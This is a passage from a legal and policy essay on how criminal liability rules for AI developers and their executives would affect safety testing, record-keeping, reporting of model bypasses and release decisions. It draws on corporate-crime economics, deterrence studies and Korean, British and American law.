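In a contested trial, the jury would decide whether the company's procedures were good enough, probably after hearing from expert witnesses. If most companies settled, as Ultra did, prosecutors would often set the standard in practice. Travers Smith's *The Compliance Conundrum* notes that a company's procedures can also matter when the Serious Fraud Office decides whether to charge and when a court passes sentence.

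Delay is a particular problem in AI cases because section 199 requires a court to judge a company's procedures as they stood when the fraud took place. If an AI case took eight years, as Ultra's did, a jury in 2034 would have to judge the precautions of 2026 and ignore everything developers had learned since. The 2023 Act requires ministers to publish guidance on fraud prevention and lets them revise it. Guidance on AI would need revising much more often, and each version would need a date so that a court could find the one in force at the time.

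A court could find OpenAI's precautions inadequate even if they were normal for the industry. Slabe reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, and that Meta reported something similar. If several leading developers had the same weakness, OpenAI could cite this in its defence. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American civil case, following industry practice was not enough. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

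There is also no agreed standard to replace industry practice. Security specialists thought OpenAI's report on the break-in left open which controls the industry should adopt, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A legislature could write precise technical rules, but Diamantis doubts that any rigid test would stay relevant for long and expects companies to find ways around it. He accepts that flexible standards are less predictable and cost more to apply.

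A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by updating detailed guidance every few months and letting companies rely on the current version, unless they knew of a danger it did not cover. The regulator would need technical staff who understood the latest models and did not depend on developers for information.

However, some precautions would hardly need updating. A company should read its own test results, pass reports of live abuse to whoever approves a release, and install a finished fix before launch. In the scam example, the jury would not need an expert on the latest safeguards to see that it was unreasonable to postpone a finished fix to keep a launch date.

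## Effects on safety work inside companies

A jury judging a company's precautions will look at its tests, abuse logs and release records. AI companies know this, so the liability rule affects whether they create those records. Economic theory suggests that personal liability can make managers more careful, but that some kinds of liability make a company less willing to look for problems.

### Why a fine on the company may not move its managers

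The company pays the fine, but its managers and staff decide how careful to be. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain why fining the company may not make them careful enough. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes wants careful employees, and it can dismiss or sue careless ones. But a dismissed employee can often find another job, and the company cannot recover more than the employee owns. These penalties are tiny compared with the harm from an accident that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

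In one example, an employee can take care at a personal cost of $2,000, which reduces the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm, but the employee considers only personal losses. If the company can withhold about $32,000 in wages after an accident, care saves the employee 3% of that, or less than $1,000, so the employee has no financial reason to take care. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, the employee stands to lose about $133,000, and care saves $4,000, which is more than it costs.

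The company benefits too. It has to pay higher wages to anyone who risks a fine, but it saves much more because there are fewer accidents.

Polinsky and Shavell note that employees may also expect to escape punishment when they work in a team and nobody can establish who was responsible. That describes the release of an AI model fairly well. The product lead in the impersonation-scam example might earn a bonus for launching on time, while the fraud comes months later and a dozen people share the blame.

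The argument fits founders less well, because many own large stakes in their companies and lose money when those companies do. It also assumes the company pays for the harm. AI developers rarely pay for their users' crimes at present, so they have less reason to discipline careless managers.

Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, also argues that the law can use managers to control corporate crime, even when they commit none themselves, because they have leverage over everyone who works for them. He thinks civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on managers' behavior.

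None of this requires strict liability for individuals. Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay whether or not anyone was careless, but punish employees only for negligence. An employee who takes enough care avoids the penalty completely under a negligence rule, but only reduces the chance of it under strict liability. The negligence rule therefore gives employees a stronger incentive to take care, and the state can threaten prison without often having to impose it. This objection to the strict reading of *Park* does not depend on that reading being unfair.

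The objection depends on courts being able to tell who was careful. If courts misjudge this, employees may take excessive care or avoid useful work. A court could easily check whether a chief executive had required reports of open bypasses, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company had tested a new model for long enough.

### Why liability can stop a company from looking

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified a problem with holding companies strictly liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its staff may prevent some crimes, but it also uncovers evidence of others, for which it can then be punished.

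*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example of how monitoring can leave a company worse off. Without monitoring, five employees commit a crime and each crime has a one in five chance of being detected, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit the crime, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two crimes but increases the company's expected costs, even before it pays for the monitoring. A bigger fine would not help, because it would increase the expected fines in both cases by the same proportion.

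Arlen and Kraakman argue that strict liability works well for measures that make wrongdoing harder without revealing it, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse, but badly for monitoring, investigating and reporting. For an AI company, training a model to refuse requests for scam scripts mostly belongs in the first group, and investigating suspicious accounts belongs in the second. A company that was strictly liable for scams would have good reason to improve the model's refusals, but might prefer not to know what its customers were doing.

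One proposed solution is to give companies a duty to monitor, investigate and report, with a much lower penalty for those that perform it. Such a duty also makes monitoring more credible to employees. A stockbroker is more likely to believe that someone listens to recorded calls if the firm faces a heavy penalty for not listening.

Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of penalties severe enough to destroy a professional firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage the firm from monitoring for misconduct. AI companies are not professional partnerships, but a suspension of business like the one Florida's attorney general has proposed could be nearly as serious for a small developer.

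The difficulty is greater when an offence requires knowledge. As Diamantis points out, an internal audit can help a company prevent crime but can also supply the knowledge that makes its conduct criminal. The collective knowledge doctrine removes the advantage of keeping the evaluator's report separate from the analyst's log, because a court would combine them. But it also makes every report more dangerous to the company, which gives the company more reason not to write one.

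### An illustrative calculation

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company can reduce the chance of serious misuse from 10% to 4% by testing a model and fixing what it finds. The table shows the overall risk of conviction, which is the chance of misuse multiplied by the chance that misuse leads to a conviction. The company faces this risk under two of the rules, and a senior officer faces it under the other.

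| Rule | Without testing | With testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| The company is guilty if it knew of the danger | 10% × 10% = 1% | 4% × 50% = 2% |
| The officer is strictly liable | 10% × 30% = 3% | 4% × 30% = 1.2% |
| The company is guilty unless it took reasonable precautions | 10% × 40% = 4% | 4% × 10% = 0.4% |

Under the knowledge rule, testing makes misuse much less likely but doubles the company's legal risk, because the test records help prove what it knew. Under the other two rules, testing reduces that risk.

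Testing cuts the chance of misuse by a factor of 2.5, so it lowers the company's overall risk of conviction unless it makes conviction after misuse more than 2.5 times as likely. Under the knowledge rule, testing makes conviction after misuse five times as likely, so the overall risk rises. If test records raised the chance of conviction after misuse from 10% to only 20%, testing would reduce the overall risk to 0.8%.

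Arlen and Kraakman's argument suggests that testing could help prosecutors discover the violation, so the assumption that tests make no difference under strict liability is questionable. But testing would still benefit the officer unless it raised the chance of conviction from 30% to at least 75%.

The reasonable-precautions defence gives the strongest incentive, but only if juries can tell real precautions from paperwork. If a company could get the 10% conviction rate by producing an impressive file without fixing anything, its overall risk of conviction would be 1%, compared with 0.4% if it did the work and 4% if it did nothing. The company might then decide that a cheap file was worth the money.

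The knowledge rule discourages companies from looking for dangers, but it has one good effect that the table does not show. It encourages them to deal with any dangers they find. A company that tests a model and ignores the results faces a risk of 10% × 50%, or 5%, which it can reduce to 2% by fixing the problems.

The doctrine of wilful blindness should reduce the advantage of not testing. If it doubled the conviction rate for companies that had avoided testing, from 10% to 20%, their overall risk of conviction would be 2%, the same as if they had tested. But a company that has never tested its model may not have the suspicion that wilful blindness requires.

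The calculation leaves out the size of the penalty, the cost of testing, civil lawsuits and the company's reputation. AI companies already test their models, partly because customers want reliable products and staff care about safety. The conviction rates are also unrealistically high, given how rarely prosecutors have charged responsible officers. If every rate were 100 times lower, testing would still raise the risk under the same rules as before and lower it under the others, but the differences might be too small to affect anyone's behaviour.

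### What studies of corporate crime have found

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of whether laws, punishments and regulation reduce corporate crime. They grouped the studies by type of measure and by study design, and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

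The research found no consistent effect of punishment on offending by individuals or companies. In 11 studies of individuals, for example, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.03, which is practically zero. Combinations of different measures did better, with average correlations of about 0.1 for both individuals and companies, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

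These results do not show that punishment fails, because most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies, and many of the studies could not establish whether the punishment came before the change in behaviour. If a regulator punishes the worst companies most, punishment will also look ineffective, because those companies will still have more violations than the rest. But the weaker studies tended to find more deterrence than the stronger ones, so better research might not show that punishment deters.

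In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Combinations of measures were again the most consistent deterrent. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. The researchers recommended consistent inspections with some cooperation or education, alongside other measures.

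More supervision isn't always better. In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) warn that managers may break rules out of defiance if they consider regulation unfair or overzealous. They reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found that many companies offended occasionally, some never did, and others did so repeatedly. They also note that companies rarely face criminal penalties, which makes the effects of such penalties hard to study.

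This research mostly concerns companies' own violations, such as pollution, whereas AI misuse also depends on what users do. It is therefore more relevant to duties that a company can perform whatever its users do, such as testing a model or closing a known bypass. For these duties, the evidence better supports regular inspections backed by several possible penalties than reliance on prison alone. But the research does not separately test the responsible officer doctrine, so it cannot show whether liability without fault deters better than liability for negligence.

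### South Korea's law on serious accidents

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022, is closer to what an AI law might do. It punishes owners, senior managers and companies whose breaches of safety duties lead to casualties, as set out in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021). A manager whose breach causes a worker's death faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to one billion won. The manager must have neglected a duty, so the law resembles liability for personal fault more than it does the strict reading of *Park*.

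At first the Act covered only businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than five billion won. Park, Woo and Lee compared changes in covered and uncovered businesses, using national accident figures from 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths nationwide, but rates of work-related disease fell significantly in construction.

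The disease result is encouraging but a little surprising, because many occupational diseases take years to develop and the study covered only two years of enforcement. It might partly reflect changes in which diseases workers reported. The study may also have missed an effect on deaths. Deaths are rare, so a modest improvement is hard to detect, and smaller businesses may have started preparing before the Act covered them, which would make the two groups look more alike.

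Raw death counts are harder to interpret. Deaths fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, according to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, but the government would not attribute the fall to the Act. In the first three months of 2026, 113 workers died, 24 fewer than a year earlier, but deaths in manufacturing rose by 79% (Kim 2026, *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*). Deaths can fall because fewer people are working on building sites, so a national total cannot separate the Act's effect from that of a downturn in construction.

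Weak enforcement may explain some of the disappointing results. By August 2025, 917 of 1,252 cases were still under investigation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Courts had acquitted an unusually high proportion of defendants and given the rest light sentences. NARS, the research service of South Korea's parliament, concluded that the Act's goals "remain unfulfilled". The Act is therefore better evidence about severe penalties that courts seldom impose on managers than about penalties imposed quickly and reliably.

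*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to show that tougher liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the effect depends on how much control executives have over workers. This matters even more for AI, because executives have far less control over scammers than a factory manager has over workers.

The Act may also have created a lot of paperwork. A few weeks after it took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described companies that were preparing documents to protect their chief executives instead of preventing accidents. This is an early impression rather than a measurement, but the court decisions show why companies would be tempted to do this. According to Bizhankook, courts most often cited two failures in guilty verdicts: the lack of a procedure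 for finding and reducing hazards (24 cases) and the lack of standards for evaluating safety managers (22 cases).

A procedure for finding hazards is valuable if people use it, but an AI company could write a procedure for reviewing abuse reports and then give the reviewers too little time to read them. Inspectors would have to check what happened to actual reports, because approved procedures would show only that the company had written them.

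Korean politicians now want to do more to prevent accidents. Financial News (2026) reported in January that accidents had "hardly decreased" and that a proposed amendment would give a larger role to honorary safety inspectors, who check workplaces for dangers.

### Manslaughter laws and bank managers

Britain's corporate manslaughter law, in force since April 2008, was a response to cases such as the ferry disaster, where no one person's guilt was enough to convict the company. A company is now guilty if a gross failure in its duty of care causes a death and the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of that failure. Prosecutors can therefore rely on the combined conduct of several managers.

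Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 provides weak evidence about deterrence. British workplace deaths had been falling for decades before the Act took effect, and a recession soon closed many building sites, so any later fall in deaths is hard to attribute to the Act. The first company convicted, in 2011, was a small geological firm whose employee had died when a trial pit collapsed. The case therefore provided little evidence of how the Act would work against a large company with many layers of management. The Act also punishes only organisations, so its effects cannot show whether personal liability makes managers more careful.

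Some Australian laws go further. Slabe, who proposed the AI offence of failing to prevent harm, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there. If negligence caused a death, employers faced fines in the tens of millions and officers up to 25 years in prison. He mentions these offences to show that legislatures can pass such laws, not that the laws save lives. The offences are more relevant to how an AI company treats its own workers than to crimes by its users.

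British banking regulation is a better model for assigning responsibility inside an AI company. Since 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban managers who fail to take reasonable steps in their own area. In a 2020 evaluation by one of the regulators, nearly all the firms surveyed said the system had improved behaviour. The survey is useful evidence of how managers experience the system, but firms have an obvious reason to answer their regulator politely, and their opinions cannot show that misconduct fell.

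In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator later fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied too readily on a supplier's assurances and had not properly checked that it was ready to run the system. The decision to release an AI model is very similar, and an executive who approved a release based on a one-page summary could face the same criticism.

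The regime mostly uses fines and bans rather than prison. A separate crime of making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail carries a maximum sentence of seven years, but prosecutors do not appear to have used it. The good reports therefore support clear responsibilities and regulatory penalties more than prison. The regime is also expensive to run, and in July 2025 the government said it wanted to halve the burden on firms.

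### What employees would stop writing down

An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe should be able to write "do not release this" in an email. If criminal liability depends on knowledge, that email may be a prosecutor's best evidence. The company's lawyers might therefore advise staff to discuss problems by telephone, or to avoid words such as "dangerous". KV Pharmaceutical's chief executive allegedly told staff to write as little as possible. An AI company could have much the same effect by sending staff a memo about careful communication.

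This would damage safety work even if everybody had good intentions. Engineers on different teams need written reports to reproduce a failure, and new employees need to learn what earlier models did. The executive approving a release needs to see disagreement as well as a recommendation.

An executive who can be convicted only on proof of knowledge or neglect may benefit from a vague, reassuring summary. A strictly liable executive gains nothing from ignorance and so has a reason to ask for bad news. But subordinates who could also count as responsible officers might become more reluctant to report it, particularly if it showed that they had missed a deadline.

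The seven-day deadline in the impersonation-scam example has a flaw of this kind. It runs from the day the company records a bypass, so a company can avoid violating the statute by not recording one. A better statute would require staff to review abuse reports at fixed intervals and log what they found. It would also count the seven days from when a careful review would have revealed the bypass, although prosecutors would find that date harder to prove.

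Criminal liability could also discourage companies from publishing evaluations. Publishing internal test results in a system card makes the evidence easier for prosecutors and victims to find, although it does not change what the company knew. A company might therefore keep testing but publish less, or publish only the tests its model passed. A legal duty to publish certain results would prevent this if it specified which tests and did not let the company choose them after seeing the scores.

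By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had given companies some form of legal privilege for their own environmental audits, and some also protected companies that disclosed and corrected the violations they found. Arlen and Kraakman thought these laws did not create proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A similar privilege for AI tests might encourage testing, but it could also hide the best evidence against a company that found a serious bypass and did not fix it.

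### Reporting too many users and delaying useful models

If failing to report a dangerous user is a crime and reporting a harmless one has no consequences for the company, a cautious manager will report almost everybody who writes about violence. Police would receive more reports than they could read, and users might stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot even when they wanted help. American financial firms, which can face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, already send the government millions of reports a year.

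OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police after banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter, although no criminal law required it to. A criminal penalty would push it to loosen them further. The law could reduce over-reporting by protecting reviewers who assessed a user carefully and decided in good faith not to call the police. The company should also have to record how many of its reports turned out to be useful, so a regulator could see whether its threshold for reporting was too low.

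A similar imbalance could delay useful models. An executive who releases a model may face prosecution if someone misuses it, but gets only a small share of the benefit to people who use it to learn, write software or understand a medical letter. Most people strongly dislike the risk of prison, and Polinsky and Shavell warn that the risk of a mistaken conviction can make employees avoid worthwhile activities, especially those employees who dislike risk.

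A little evidence from Korea suggests that executives' liability can affect decisions outside the area a legislature had in mind. According to Asia Business Daily, a study in the *Journal of Asian Economics* found that the accident law's costs and uncertainty might discourage companies from making long-term environmental, social and governance investments. The study did not look at AI or product launches, so it supports only this general point.

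Some delay is desirable. If the company in the scam example had delayed the release by a few days to install the finished fix, the pensioners might have kept their savings, and the delay would have done little harm. Over-deterrence begins when a company delays for months because its executives cannot tell what would satisfy a court. A repair deadline is less likely to cause such delays, because executives can tell when they have met it.

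### Who pays the executive's fine

A fine on an executive has little effect if the company pays it. Polinsky and Shavell do not object to insurance or indemnity (a company's promise to cover an employee's costs), provided that the company and employee together pay for the whole harm. They reason that the company will then weigh the benefit of protecting its staff against the cost of making them less careful. But AI companies rarely pay for the whole harm from misuse, so this condition would usually not be met.

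Strict liability makes indemnity particularly likely. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company may pay an officer's criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe that the conduct was unlawful. A blameless executive who could be convicted only under strict liability would meet that test. The company could then pay the fine and the legal fees, though the executive would still have a criminal record.

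A legislature could forbid companies to pay their executives' fines, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does for the fines it imposes on firms' staff. Companies could still raise salaries in advance to compensate for the risk, as Polinsky and Shavell expect them to. This weakens the deterrent less than indemnity does, because executives keep the higher salary whether or not they are fined and so still lose money by being careless.

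Higher pay could also make it easier to recruit a scapegoat, such as a "head of compliance" who accepts the legal risk but has no power to stop a launch. That is another reason to tie liability to real authority.

Prison avoids the problem of indemnity, because a company cannot serve an executive's sentence. But the ease of passing fines on to the company is a poor reason to imprison an executive who was not negligent.

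### Credit for companies that report themselves

The US sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991, are meant to reward companies for finding their own wrongdoing. Companies can receive lower fines if they have an effective compliance programme, report a crime or cooperate with investigators. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the reductions are too small to make up for the greater risk of punishment these steps bring. The percentage reductions are smallest for large companies whose managers were involved, even though the authorities most need help in those cases. She cites evidence that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before.

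In the illustrative calculation, testing doubled the risk of conviction under the knowledge rule from 1% to 2%. A company that tested would therefore need its penalty cut by more than half before testing lowered its expected penalty. A 30% discount would still leave it worse off than if it had not tested.

Declining to prosecute is a much bigger reward. The Justice Department began to encourage this for well-behaved companies in 1999. Since May 2025, its Criminal Division has promised not to prosecute companies that voluntarily report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and put things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Arlen supports leaving such decisions to prosecutors and opposes a compliance defence, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. Her position conflicts with the reasonable-procedures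 defence in failure-to-prevent offences. One advantage of her approach is that prosecutors can insist on a prompt report and help with convicting individuals, whereas a company with a compliance defence could win at trial because of its procedures without having reported anything to the authorities.

The disadvantage is that an AI company deciding whether to disclose a bypass today cannot be sure that prosecutors will keep the same policy for the next five years. A statute could protect a company from prosecution over a bypass if the company reported it within a few days, fixed it by the deadline and had not hidden earlier abuse. The protection should depend on the fix, because otherwise a company could report 1,000 bypasses, fix none of them and be safer from prosecution than a company that had never looked for any.

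A company that has performed all its duties should still pay something for the harm. Arlen and Kraakman would charge it the cost of the wrongdoing divided by the chance of detection. If pensioners lost £2 million and the authorities detected one such case in four, the company would pay £8 million. This gives the company a reason to prevent misuse as well as report it, but it assumes the company ought to bear the cost of misuse, which is more debatable when an independent criminal caused the loss. A civil payment would create the same incentive without convicting a company that had met its legal duties.

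### Protecting the people who object

Employees can report dangers that their managers would rather not hear about, but only if it is safe to do so. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, more than £640,000 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising an executive the bank had recruited. The case shows that regulators can use personal penalties to protect internal critics, as well as to punish the failures those critics report.

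California's 2025 law on frontier models protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide a way to report them anonymously. It defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The law would probably not help the abuse analyst in the scam example, even though many pensioners might lose their savings. A law that punished companies for leaving bypasses open would need to protect anyone who reported a bypass.

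Under a knowledge rule, protecting whistleblowers could give a company that wanted to avoid liability another reason to run fewer tests or show the results to fewer people, because any employee might reveal a damaging result. The protection should therefore come with a duty to test and keep records. The law should also protect employees who complain that the company has failed to run a required test, because in that case there will be no damaging result to reveal.
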